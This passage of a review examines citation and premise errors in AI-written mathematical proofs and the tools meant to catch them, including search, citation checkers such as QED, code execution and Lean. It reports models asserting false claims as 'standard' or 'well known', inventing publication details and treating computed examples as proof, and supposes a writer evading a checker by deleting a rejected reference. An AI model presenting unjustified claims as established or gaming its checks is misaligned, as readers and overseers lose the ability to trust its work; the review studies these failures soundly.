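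A program with a very loose matching rule matched 16 of the proofs' 22 citations to arXiv records. Five of the other six came from Question 5. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee could not find one of the six, a set of lecture notes credited to "HillHopkins". They neither confirmed that any citation was fabricated nor established that all 22 were real.

A manual check found that every proof contained at least one essential claim the model had not justified. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee call this "premise smuggling", a broader category than uncited premises. In one proof of Question 2, for example, the model used a real formula by Jacquet, Piatetski-Shapiro and Shalika but ignored an extra factor that the formula does not cover. In two proofs of Question 5, it extended classical results to a more general setting without proving them there. These three errors are closer to misapplied theorems (level 4).

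In four of the eight proofs, the model explicitly presented the claim as standard or obvious. A program that searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", then had a language model judge each match, caught those four but missed the other four.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee chose the three questions because First Proof's organisers had already reported fabricated citations or unsupported premises in answers to them, so the result of eight out of eight is not an error rate for mathematics in general. Only one person did the manual check.

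### The false claim in Question 1

Question 1 concerns the $\Phi^4_3$ measure $\mu$, a probability distribution from quantum field theory. Its samples are very rough random fields on a three-dimensional torus, which is a box with opposite faces joined. The question is whether adding the same smooth function $\psi$, not identically zero, to every sample gives a distribution equivalent to $\mu$, meaning that both give probability zero to exactly the same sets.

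In one run, Gemini asserted that $\mu$ is equivalent to the Gaussian free field $\mu_0$, a simpler random field, and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". It gave no proof or reference. If the claim were true, the answer would follow quickly. Write $T_\psi$ for the shift and $\sim$ for equivalence. The Cameron–Martin theorem, which is real and applies here, says that shifting the free field by a smooth function gives an equivalent distribution. Therefore

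$$T_\psi^*\mu \;\sim\; T_\psi^*\mu_0 \;\sim\; \mu_0 \;\sim\; \mu.$$

The middle step is the theorem, and the other two steps depend on the false claim. In three dimensions, $\mu$ and $\mu_0$ are mutually singular, so some set has probability one under $\mu_0$ and zero under $\mu$. The correct answer to Question 1 is that $\mu$ and its shifted version are also mutually singular.

Coin tosses show how two distributions can be singular and still look similar. Take a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Either coin can produce any finite sequence of heads and tails. But if the tosses continue forever, the share of heads tends to 50% for the fair coin and 60% for the other, with probability one.

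The false claim is tempting because physicists and mathematicians often write the measure as

$$d\mu(\varphi)=Z^{-1}e^{-V(\varphi)}\,d\mu_0(\varphi).$$

In one and two dimensions, the measure has a density relative to the free field. In three dimensions, $V$ needs an additional correction that grows without limit at small scales, so the formula is only a formal expression. The two therefore can't be assumed equivalent just because the formula looks like the free field multiplied by a positive weight.

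### Would search have caught it?

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee argue that retrieval would not have prevented the failures they found, because a model can make a false claim without citing anything. The setup they describe has no search tool, and they acknowledge that they could not test retrieval directly.

The literature clearly contradicts the claim in Question 1. Barashkov and Gubinelli's paper *The $\Phi^4_3$ measure via Girsanov's theorem* (2020) devotes a section to proving that the measure is singular with respect to the free field. *Singularity of solutions to singular SPDEs* (2024) proves the same result by another method, and *Invariant Gibbs measures for the three-dimensional wave equation with a Hartree nonlinearity* (2020) states it in a discussion of earlier work. A model that searched for the claim and read the relevant page of any of these papers would probably have found that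 the claim was false.

But the model first has to look up a claim that it presents as common knowledge, and even then it may misread what it finds. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026), a collection of attempted answers, also answers "Yes" to Question 1, with "medium-high" confidence. It supports the false premise by citing Barashkov and Gubinelli's paper for the "absolute continuity structure" of the measure, but the paper contradicts that premise. Barashkov and Gubinelli prove absolute continuity relative to a different reference measure, which is itself singular with respect to the free field.

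Systems with search haven't settled the matter either. In First Proof's own tests, GPT-5.2 Pro found Martin Hairer's sketch of the solution online but misdescribed it. Feng and colleagues report that Aletheia returned no answer to Question 1 in either of its two runs. Returning no answer is better than giving a false proof, but it doesn't show whether search helped Aletheia reject the premise.

The audit therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Banerjee and Bhattacharjee draw. Search can't correct a premise that the model never checks, but nobody knows how many of these eight proofs a model with search would have corrected.

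### Old results that look new

A search can also miss an existing solution to a problem, so that a model or its users present an old result as new. The best counts of this error come from Paul Erdős's problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website as "open" or "solved". In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia on all 700 problems then labelled open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026).

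| Result | Problems |
|---|---|
| Labelled open on the website | 700 |
| Aletheia returned a potentially correct answer | 212 |
| Mathematicians could clearly grade the answer | 200 |
| The answer was technically correct | 63 |
| The answer also addressed the intended question | 13 |
| Someone had already solved the problem | 9 |
| The solution, or part of it, appeared to be new | 4 |

In the small group of nine problems with earlier solutions, Aletheia's search found the solution in the literature for five and missed it for four. For those four, Aletheia wrote its own proof, and people later found that the result was already known. The search may have missed more, because Feng and colleagues think it plausible that people had also found the four apparently new results before.

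At one point the team had counted nine new solutions. The number fell to four because they and other mathematicians found earlier work or decided that an answer did not address the intended problem, not because the mathematics was wrong. Feng and colleagues describe these checks as the longest and hardest part of the project.

The last correction came after the paper was posted. Wouter van Doorn pointed out that Aletheia's solution to problem 935 used the same construction as a comment he had written on the website's page for problem 367 twelve days before the experiment began. Aletheia had not opened that page, according to its logs. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) still gives the earlier count of five new and eight known solutions.

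Problem 397 shows how a simple result can escape a search. It asks whether only finitely many products of central binomial coefficients, $\binom{2m}{m}$, are equal when all the numbers $m$ involved are different. Aletheia found an infinite family of equal products. For every $k\ge3$, the numbers in

$$\{k,\;2k-2,\;8k^2-8k+2\}\quad\text{and}\quad\{k-1,\;2k,\;8k^2-8k+1\}$$

give the same product. With $k=3$, this becomes

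$$\binom{6}{3}\binom{8}{4}\binom{100}{50}=\binom{4}{2}\binom{12}{6}\binom{98}{49}.$$

GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, later found the same solution together. The problem then turned out to be nearly identical to one from a 2012 test to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. On a forum page about that test, one person had called it "too easy". A search for the Erdős problem by name would probably miss a forum page that gives only a formula.

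Problem 1089 is to find how many points in $d$-dimensional space are needed to guarantee at least $n$ different distances between them. Bannai and Bannai had answered its main question in a brief remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked it. Aletheia cited the 1983 sequel, but its logs contain no record of it opening the 1981 paper. It might have found the remark by following the sequel's references.

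Human searches had failed on these problems too, which is why the website still listed them as open. Feng and colleagues nevertheless say that human mathematicians very rarely publish a result that is already known. They think this happens more often with AI because many of the solutions are so simple that nobody would have paid attention to them if a person had found them.

The problem also affects larger projects. In *Bolzano*, Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) ran an AI system on about 3,800 problems from research papers and estimate that it solved about 200. The models that wrote the proofs had no web search, but other AI agents searched the literature beforehand to exclude solved problems. The team still lists rediscoveries among the failures, without saying how many. Some may come from unscreened problems, because the screening was introduced only after the project had begun.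 *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems for testing AI, also had to remove a problem whose answer was already in the literature.

### Forgotten solutions that search found

Search has also prevented false claims of novelty. GPT-5.2 Pro's answer to Erdős problem 333 briefly attracted attention on social media, where people thought this was the first Erdős problem solved entirely by AI. The Aletheia team corrected them, because its agent had already found that the answer follows from a theorem in a 1977 paper by Erdős and D. J. Newman that predates the problem.

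In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the Erdős problems website had not marked as solved, and notable partial results for ten more. According to *From Solvers to Research*, by June 2026 a community wiki started by Terence Tao had recorded AI-assisted literature searches for 77 Erdős problems. It also listed 24 problems that AI had worked on mostly by itself before someone found comparable earlier work.

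These numbers can't be combined into a success rate, because nobody knows how many of the "open" problems already have a solution in an old paper. They do show that AI search can find work that specialists have missed. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence about whether a problem has been solved.

A model can find the right source and still cite it incorrectly. For problem 1105, Aletheia correctly identified a manuscript by Yuan that answers half of the question. It then invented publication details for the manuscript, which was still unpublished.

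### Fake references inside search engines

A model that searches for a fabricated reference may find it, because fabricated references now appear in published papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also examined 2,241 biology preprints that had untraceable references and were later published in journals, and found that 85.3% of the likely fabricated references remained in the published versions.

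Google Scholar creates entries for works that it knows only from other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found a steep rise since 2024 in references that match no real publication but already have such an entry. If a preprint cites the invented sequel to Green and Tao's paper, the sequel may then appear in Google Scholar with its authors, title and journal, and the next model that searches for it will find what seems to be confirmation. Zhao and colleagues' own check could also miss such fakes, because they accept a reference as real if Google Scholar shows that several papers cite a work with the same title.

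No document exists for these entries, so a system that must open every source before citing it would reject them. But some fake papers do have text. *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) reports on a study of names that language models often give to made-up experts, such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. The researchers found 1,655 records under such names on Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. The records listed journals that do not exist and had false publication dates.

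Anyone with a free account can get a real DOI from Zenodo, so a database lookup would find these records. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar also list works under the invented names. A level 1 check tests only whether the cited work exists, so these works would pass even though their authors and journals don't exist.

This evidence doesn't show how often models retrieve fake references and cite them. The biomedical audit of 26 models found that they rarely repeated existing fabrications, so the effect may still be small. But fabricated references are becoming more common. Badalova and Mayr describe a study in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, and in one of every 277 in early 2026. Comparable figures for mathematics would require a separate audit.

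### Preprints, versions and abstracts

A model can cite a real paper, quote its theorem exactly and apply it where all its hypotheses hold, and the theorem can still be false. The four levels of citation error do not cover this case, because the mistake is in the source. According to Liu, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and a model that searched before the withdrawal could have found one of them and used its result. Mathematicians who cite preprints face the same risk, but a person in the field may hear that a proof has failed, while a model may find only an old copy of the paper.

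A model can also give the wrong theorem number when the numbering changes between versions of a paper. Suppose Theorem 3.4 in the first arXiv version becomes Theorem 3.5 in the journal because the author added a result before it. A model that reads the preprint but cites the journal article will send the reader to the wrong statement. This looks like a misquoted source, although the article does contain the result. The model can avoid the problem by citing the version it read.

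Paywalls may cause more serious errors. When a model can't open an article, it may base its citation on the abstract, which often leaves out some of the main result's conditions. The link and bibliographic details would be correct, but the model could not check whether the theorem applied. It is unknown how often any of these three errors occurs in AI-written proofs.

### Does a real link make readers more trusting?

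A reader who clicks on a citation and finds a real paper may assume that it contains the theorem, which can't happen when the paper is invented. If readers often make this assumption, search could make false citations less common but more convincing.

In the closest experiment, *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed 560 US adults answers that GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 had written to general questions. Each participant rated the accuracy of three correct answers, three with minor errors and three with major errors on a scale from 1 to 5. One group saw only the answers, a second also saw three Google results for each question, and a third had to search for themselves.

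| Answer | No search results | Results provided | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor error | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major error | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Nahar and colleagues found that search results made people more sceptical of false answers, but only those who searched for themselves gave correct answers higher ratings. The ratings do not show that people trusted answers simply because search results appeared next to them, a possibility the researchers had considered before the experiment. Even with search results, participants rated answers with minor errors above the middle of the scale.

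The experiment does not settle the question for misquoted theorems. About 91% of the search results contained a correct answer, so participants could often see the contradiction easily. A link to a misquoted paper helps the reader much less, because the title and subject look right and it may take hours to confirm that the paper doesn't contain the theorem. A more relevant test would give mathematicians the same false lemma with no citation, an invented citation, or a link to a real paper, and measure how often they accept it.

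## Checking citations after they are written

A model that searches while it writes decides what to look up, whereas a citation checker works through finished text and tries to refute every citation. The checker's task is narrower because it only has to find out whether a named paper contains a stated result, while a model in the middle of a proof may not know the name of the theorem it needs. The checker also examines citations that the writer never doubted. One attempted answer to First Proof's Question 1 cited Barashkov and Gubinelli for a property that their paper contradicts, and a checker that opened the paper could have noticed the contradiction.

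Some checkers only test web addresses, while others read the cited theorem. Most published measurements concern the simpler kind, which covers levels 1 and 2.

### Replacing dead links

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (April 2026), three models answered 435 expert-written questions and could call a program to check URLs. The 83-line Python program requests each page and labels its URL as live, dead but archived, dead with no archived copy, or unclassified. The models could then replace bad links and test the replacements.

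| Model | Dead links without checker | Dead links with checker | Unclassified with checker | Links per question, main test | Links per question, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% | 46.4 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% | 10.7 | 9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% | 28.3 | 18.4 |

Gemini's result is the most convincing, because Gemini gave almost as many links as in the main test. It was also the only model that checked its links in a separate turn, after writing the answer. GPT-5.1 and Claude called the checker in the same turn as they searched, so their results are weaker evidence about checking afterwards.

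GPT-5.1's figures are harder to interpret. Its starting rate of 16.0% is nearly twice the 8.5% in the main test, even though the checker counts fewer kinds of failure as dead, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The paper also reports that 0.6% of all the links GPT-5.1 proposed were dead but archived and 1.8% were probably invented. The 0.6% in the table apparently covers only the final answers, so the figures may be compatible. Even if the final rate were 2.4%, the sum of those two shares, it would be a large improvement on 16.0%.

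Access to a checker did not help every model. In a preliminary test, GPT-5-nano called the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had already rejected. After up to 14 rounds of correction, 48 invented addresses remained, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were not live.

The unclassified links are a larger problem than the low rates of dead links suggest. The checker calls a link dead only if the server reports that the page does not exist. If the site blocks automated visitors, demands payment or responds too slowly, the link stays unclassified. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch opened 600 unclassified links in a real browser, all from answers written without the checker. Of these, 32% showed the page, 57% showed a paywall or a block page, and 11% were dead. If the same share of each model's unclassified links were dead when it used the checker, between 1.4% and 2.2% of each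 model's links would be dead but unclassified. For Gemini and Claude, that is more than the share the checker labelled dead.

A live link also doesn't show whether a citation is correct at levels 3 and 4. The link to Green and Tao's paper works even if a proof wrongly credits the paper with the exact count of progressions or misapplies Theorem 1.2 to the doubling set. The experiment did not test whether the replacement pages supported the claims. A model could therefore pass by replacing an invented address with the address of any working page on the same subject, which would turn a fabricated reference into a misquoted source.

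### Correcting bibliographic details

The best evidence for level 2 comes from *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*. Even with web search, the three models it tested got only about half of their entries fully right. The issue number was the least reliable detail, correct 72.0% of the time, followed by the DOI (75.5%), the page range (77.5%) and the title (80.6%). The year was correct 88.3% of the time. Accuracy on new papers fell most for page ranges. The models gave the right range for 93.2% of highly cited papers but only 41.4% of papers from 2025 and 2026.

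Rao and Callison-Burch then tested a deterministic lookup, a program that fetches the stored record for a DOI or other identifier without any model rewriting it. In one version, the model could call the lookup while it searched and wrote. In the other, a program looked up the record after the model wrote its entry, and the model then revised the entry to match the record. The table shows the share of bibliographic fields that were correct.

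| Model | Search only | Lookup while writing | Lookup afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | not tested | 94.9% |

When the lookup came after writing, the share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. Revision introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct, compared with 4.8% when the models used the lookup while writing.

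Rao and Callison-Burch credit the better result to separating retrieval from revision, but the later lookup also appears to have received the paper's address or DOI from the benchmark's own records. A model that used the lookup during writing had to find the identifier itself. A checker in everyday use has only what the model wrote, so the results for lookup during writing are a safer guide. Those results are still good, with GPT-5 getting 69.2% of its entries fully right, up from 46.1%, and Claude getting 70.4%, up from 53.0%.

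The lookup used the same service that supplied much of the answer key, which could have inflated the improvement. Rao and Callison-Burch repeated the analysis for the three fields in which they had also consulted an independent database and found larger gains, so the shared source probably doesn't explain the improvement. None of the four fields in the study was mathematics.

A lookup works best when the model has the right paper but lacks some details. Lookups during writing corrected 49.2% of missing details, but only 18.1% of invented details and 14.9% of details taken from another paper. If the model has confused two papers, it may look up the wrong one.

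Automatic correction can hide a fabricated reference. Suppose the later lookup has only the title of the invented Green–Tao sequel and finds the real paper. The program ignores common words such as "the" and accepts a match if at least 30% of the distinct words in the two titles appear in both. Here six out of nine do, or 67%. The model then compares the titles too, and if it also accepts the match, it replaces the invented entry with a correct one for the real paper. The proof then cites Green and Tao's paper for the exact count, which that paper does not prove. It would be safer for the checker to report the mismatch than to repair it.

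Another approach is to stop the model from writing references at all. In the system described in *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), one agent plans six to ten searches before drafting begins. An ordinary program then runs them on Semantic Scholar, ranks the results by citation count, and downloads ready-made bibliography entries until it has 8 to 15. This should prevent most fabricated references and bibliographic errors. But ranking by citation count would tend to leave out the specialist papers that mathematical proofs rely on. A model limited to the list might also cite the most closely related paper on it, even if that paper doesn't contain the lemma it needs.

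### When more lookups cause more false alarms

Giving a model tools to check citations can make it worse at recognizing real ones. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested checkers on real and false BibTeX entries, mostly for machine-learning papers. Working from memory, GPT-5.1 caught 83.7% of the false entries and wrongly flagged 41.1% of the real ones. With up to five database lookups per entry, it caught 96.7% but wrongly flagged 47.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-alarm rate rose from about 13% to 43% when it could call a checking program.

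The models tended to flag an entry as soon as one database had no match. Every database has gaps, probably more in mathematics, so this rule wrongly flags many real papers. New papers are also at risk of being wrongly flagged. GPT-5.1 without lookups flagged 75.9% of the real entries for papers from 2024 and 2025.

Kim and colleagues got much better results by running a rule-based program first and sending only the unresolved entries to a model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, this combination caught 99.0% of the false entries and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the real ones. If 2% of references were false, about 35% of those it flagged would be false, compared with 4% for GPT-5.1 with database lookups. Because Kim and colleagues developed the rule-based program alongside the benchmark, they treat its performance as an upper limit.

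### QED and its five checks

*QED* (June 2026) describes an open-source system that, unlike these checkers, reads the theorem. It writes research-level proofs and checks their citations at all four levels. The model that writes the proof must fill in a fixed form for every borrowed result. *QED*'s public documentation from April 2026 lists the form's fields as the title, authors, web address, location within the source, exact statement, and use in the proof. A separate model call then makes five checks. It receives the problem and the proof but not the writer's reasoning.

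| Check | Error level | What it could catch in the Green–Tao example |
|---|---|---|
| The web address works | 1 | The invented sequel, if its address is invented too |
| Title and authors match | 1 and 2 | The sequel with the real paper's address, or a wrong co-author |
| The statement is at the stated place | 3 | The exact count, cited as a numbered theorem |
| The wording matches the source | 3 | Theorem 1.2 without its density condition |
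| All hypotheses hold in the proof | 4 | Theorem 1.2 applied to the doubling set |

A fixed citation form, with a quoted statement and a theorem number, makes the writer commit to a precise claim that a checker can look up in the paper. A citation such as "by a theorem of Green and Tao" gives the checker little to refute.

An exact quotation can still misrepresent its source. The formula for the number of progressions appears in Green and Tao's introduction, so a proof that quoted it and gave the introduction as the location could pass the middle checks. The checker would also have to notice that the surrounding text calls the formula a conjecture. An exact quotation can also leave out a hypothesis that the paper states elsewhere as a convention, like the Hausdorff condition in the earlier topology example.

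QED has a second verifier that can examine uncited premises, which its citation check can't. If a proof passes the citation check and the other structural tests, this verifier goes through the proof's assertions one at a time, quotes the justification for each, and tests the logic. The system also requires the writer to mark every difficult original step and forbids words such as "clearly" and "obviously" inside those steps. Without such a verifier, a writer could satisfy a citation checker by deleting a rejected reference and calling the claim well known.

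### What the evidence for QED supports

QED's developers report that a "high percentage" of citations were faulty without a dedicated checker, but they don't give the figure. They group together invented theorem statements, wrong attributions, dead links and sources that don't support the claims. They also give no percentage with the checker on, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

They removed parts of the system and reran it on two probability problems that the full system had solved. Without the fixed citation form, the writer cited results without stating them precisely. In some attempts it misstated a theorem, so that the theorem no longer applied, and in others it applied the theorem correctly but explained the application poorly. Without the citation check, one attempt based a key step on a theorem found only in unpublished research notes.

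That last case is a weak test of whether the checker catches false citations, because the notes existed and apparently contained the theorem. The fault was that readers couldn't verify the source. The developers describe these experiments as diagnostic and do not count the errors with and without each part. The closest substitute is the comparison of systems in First Proof's second round, but those systems differed in much more than citation checking.

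QED's verifier, running on GPT-5.5, examined 214 candidate proofs that the system had written with the same model across 18 research projects. It accepted 17, and the mathematicians who had contributed the problems judged all 17 correct.

This result supports the pipeline as a whole, because QED accepted a proof only if it passed every test. The system compared the problem statement word by word, looked for missing parts, checked the citations, examined the structure of the argument, and tested each step. Even if the citation check had approved every reference, the other tests could still have rejected all the bad proofs, giving the same 17 out of 17. To isolate the effect of the citation check, the developers would need to report how many of the 197 rejected proofs failed only because of a citation, and whether experts agreed with those rejections.

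The sample of 17 proofs is also small. Even if the proofs were independent, the result would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 16% at the 95% level. They probably aren't independent, since QED solved only five of the 18 projects, so several of the accepted proofs must come from the same project. The result also doesn't measure how many correct proofs the verifier rejected.

### Cost and closed sources

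Testing an address takes only a web request and perhaps a search of the archive, so a program can check the addresses in a whole reference list with very little computation. Finding a theorem in a long paper and comparing its hypotheses with a proof takes a capable model much more work. It therefore makes sense to test the addresses first. QED similarly skips step-by-step verification when a proof fails an earlier test.

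QED's developers report only the total cost of each successful project, which ranged from about $50 to $1,000. These totals include the literature survey, repeated proof attempts, and all the checks, so they don't show how much citation checking adds. Even the full cost may be reasonable for a mathematician who would otherwise spend days on a proof that depends on a false lemma, but it would be excessive for correcting page numbers.

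Paywalls limit the more demanding checks. A checker can confirm a book's title and authors from a catalogue, but it can't find Theorem 4.7 in a book it can't open. Failing the citation may reject a good one, while passing it approves a theorem that nobody has checked. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) criticises existing detectors for giving only yes-or-no verdicts, with no category for unresolved evidence. Mathematics particularly needs that category. Once a citation is marked unresolved, someone with library access can look up the theorem, or the model can try to prove it.

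A strict checker could also change which sources a model cites. If a proof passes more easily when every source is freely available, the model may cite an arXiv preprint instead of the standard textbook. The citation is then easier to check, but the preprint may contain an error that the textbook does not.

### Whether the checker shares the writer's errors

QED's developers at first used the same model, in separate calls, to write proofs and to check them. They report that the verifier often missed subtle flaws and accepted more bad proofs. Separate calls keep the writer's reasoning out of the checker's input, but a model that writes a false claim may also accept it when checking.

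Yet the 17 upheld proofs came from a system that used GPT-5.5 for both jobs. The fixed citation form and the division into narrow checks may have overcome the problem, or 17 proofs may have been too few to reveal it. The developers did not compare same-model and mixed-model checking on the same proofs, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

A simple calculation shows how much shared errors could matter. Suppose two checkers each miss a share $m$ of the false citations, and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$. The share that both miss is

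$$m^2+\rho\,m(1-m).$$

If two checkers each miss 10% of false citations and their errors are independent, 1% of the false citations get past both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the share rises to 5.5%, and with perfect correlation the second checker catches nothing that the first missed.

Using models from different companies should make errors less correlated, and QED can require that verifiers built on Claude, GPT and Gemini all approve a proof. But different models can make the same mistake. In First Proof, Shmuel Weinberger had already seen other models misuse the Euler characteristic the same way Aletheia later did. In Kim and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had similarly high rates of false alarms when they used the same checking tool.

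Shared errors should matter least when the checker compares a citation with an outside document. Even a model that would accept the Livingston–Naik paper from memory can search the journal and find no such article. The source is less help in judging whether a theorem's hypotheses hold, because it lists the conditions but doesn't show whether the new proof meets them. The checker has to rely on its own mathematical reasoning for that, unless someone translates the argument for a proof assistant.

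## Code execution, computer algebra and proof assistants

Developers also give models tools that do mathematics, because whether a theorem's hypotheses hold is a mathematical question. Models can use Python to run calculations and test a claim on many examples. Computer algebra systems manipulate formulas exactly, for instance by factoring a polynomial. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every logical step of a proof written in its formal language. These tools can show that a statement is false, or that it follows from other statements, but they don't search the literature, so they can't show that a cited paper exists or contains the claimed result.

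### One false lemma that a computation refutes, and one that it doesn't

Suppose a proof contains the uncited premise "It is well known that the coefficients of every cyclotomic polynomial are 0, 1 or −1." The cyclotomic polynomials $\Phi_1,\Phi_2,\dots$ are the factors of $x^n-1$ that do not split further over the whole numbers:

$$x^n-1=\prod_{d\mid n}\Phi_d(x).$$

For example, the factors in $x^6-1=(x-1)(x+1)(x^2+x+1)(x^2-x+1)$ are cyclotomic polynomials. The premise that every coefficient is 0, 1 or −1 is true of the first 104 cyclotomic polynomials, so anyone who worked out a few by hand would probably believe it. A computer algebra system can list the first 200 almost instantly, and $\Phi_{105}$ refutes the premise because it contains the terms $-2x^7$ and $-2x^{41}$. If the model had cited a paper for the premise, the calculation would still show that it is false, but not whether the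 paper was invented, misquoted or mistaken.

The false claim that a model attributed to Galambos is much harder to test. The claim is that for almost every whole number $n$, the prime factors $p_1<p_2<\dots$ satisfy $p_j>p_1\cdots p_{j-1}$ for all $j$ beyond some fixed $j_0$. If $j_0=5$, the inequality restricts only numbers with at least six different prime factors, and only 2,293 of the first million numbers have that many. The other 99.8% satisfy the condition automatically, so a program that checked the first million numbers would find almost perfect agreement with the false claim.

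Larger numbers barely help, because the average number of different prime factors grows only like $\log\log n$ and reaches ten for numbers with more than 7,000 digits. The number $30030=2\cdot3\cdot5\cdot7\cdot11\cdot13$ violates the inequality, since 13 is less than 2,310, but this doesn't disprove the claim, because a claim about almost all numbers allows exceptions.

### How much code helps

Google DeepMind's Aletheia could run Python as well as search the web, but Feng and colleagues report that Python brought "only marginal improvements" against computational hallucinations. They suggest that Gemini already calculates well and that further gains may require more specialised tools. This is plausible, since wrong calculations were the less common kind of hallucination even without tools. As with search, they publish no error rates, so readers cannot tell how small the improvement was.

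Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, give figures for correct answers and quality of reasoning, but not for fabrication. They collected 1,679 competition problems for which GPT-5 judged Python useful but not sufficient for a full solution, and tested seven models on 1,000 of them, with and without access to code. For problems that a model answered correctly, GPT-5 also compared the two solutions and chose the one with fewer reasoning errors. The last two columns show how often it preferred each version.

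| Model | Correct without code | Correct with code | Reasoning preferred without code | Reasoning preferred with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 58.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 49.0% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 56.0% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 52.7% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 54.6% | 45.4% |
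| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Code execution raised the average share of correct answers from 37.8% to 43.3%, but o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 account for more than four fifths of the gain. The two Gemini models gained less than one percentage point each. Their small gains fit Google DeepMind's finding, although both are older and weaker than the model behind Aletheia.

The abstract's claim that reasoning "consistently deteriorates" with code is too strong. The judge preferred the solutions without code for five of the seven models, but it clearly preferred Claude Opus 4's solutions with code. The abstract's figure of "up to 41.5% more often" is the relative difference between 58.6% and 41.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. With code, the share of the reference solution's steps missing from the model's solution rose for all seven models, from 46.2% to 48.8% on average. This increase is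 small, and the measure also penalises a model for taking a different but valid route.

Code also changed the kinds of error the models made. GPT-5 found fewer mistakes in algebra and arithmetic, but it found more logical gaps, unsupported assumptions and unsuitable strategies in nearly every model's work. Unsupported assumptions are the category most like uncited premises, so a tool that corrects calculations may leave a proof with more claims that a citation check would not examine.

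### Computed evidence in place of proof

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this pattern "Tool-Induced Myopia", in which a model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. It solved a few cases with algebra, then wrote a program to test all 15 pairings for each starting number up to some limit. The program found three sets, starting at 1, 2 and 6. The model wrote that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions" and gave them as its answer.

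The answer is correct, but a search up to a limit doesn't rule out larger solutions. A short argument fills the gap. If the smallest number is $n$, the two products on one side add up to at least $n(n+3)+(n+1)(n+2)$, and the product on the other side is at most $(n+4)(n+5)$. A solution therefore requires

$$2n^2+6n+2\le n^2+9n+20,$$

which simplifies to $(n-6)(n+3)\le 0$, so $n$ is at most 6. Only 90 cases remain, and the program had already checked them. With this bound, its output completes a proof.

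The researchers read ten correct answers from each model and found such substitution in 54% of them. They had chosen the answers whose reasoning looked weakest on their automatic measures, so the rate among all answers could be much lower. The more times a model ran code, the more the judge tended to prefer solutions without code. But models probably run code more often on harder problems, so running code may not have caused the weaker reasoning.

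The researchers partly corrected the habit in GPT-4.1. When they told it to treat code results only as hints, the judge preferred the new solutions to the ordinary ones with code 52.7% of the time, but the share of correct answers fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. Training the model to favour derivations over solutions that relied on code output worked better. The judge preferred the trained model's solutions 58.2% of the time, and 27.6% of the model's answers were correct.

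### What changes in a formal proof

Proofs in Lean usually use results from its main library, Mathlib, which according to Lu et al. contains more than 400,000 theorems and definitions. The proof refers to a library theorem by its exact name instead of a citation. Lean looks up the name, retrieves the stored statement, and requires a proof of each hypothesis. If the name doesn't exist, Lean rejects the proof with an error.

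A finished Lean proof can't rely on an invented library theorem. It can't misquote a theorem either, because Lean uses the stored statement, not the model's memory of it. Lean also rejects a proof that misapplies a theorem, because a hypothesis is left unproved. Unproved claims can still get in if the writer uses `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or adds the claim as a new axiom. Careful evaluations such as *LeanCat* (2025), a test on 100 problems in category theory, reject proofs that use `sorry` or add axioms.

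Models often invent library names. *Construction-Verification* (2026) classified 3,189 error messages from DeepSeek-R1's attempts at applied mathematics and found that 47% came from references to theorems or definitions that do not exist. One invented name was `convexHull_eq_sInter`, for the standard fact that the convex hull of a set is the intersection of all convex sets containing it. Mathlib has this fact under the name `convexHull_eq_iInter`. The 47% is a share of error messages, so it doesn't measure what share of names were invented or what share of proofs failed because of them.

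*MA-ProofBench* (2026), a test on 200 theorems in analysis, distinguishes two faults that both produce an "unknown identifier" error. In one, the model makes up a plausible name that follows Mathlib's naming conventions. In the other, the theorem exists but the model leaves out part of its full name, which is more like a bibliographic error than a fabrication. A count of these errors therefore overstates how many theorems a model has invented. The two faults, together with unfinished proofs, were the main causes of failure.

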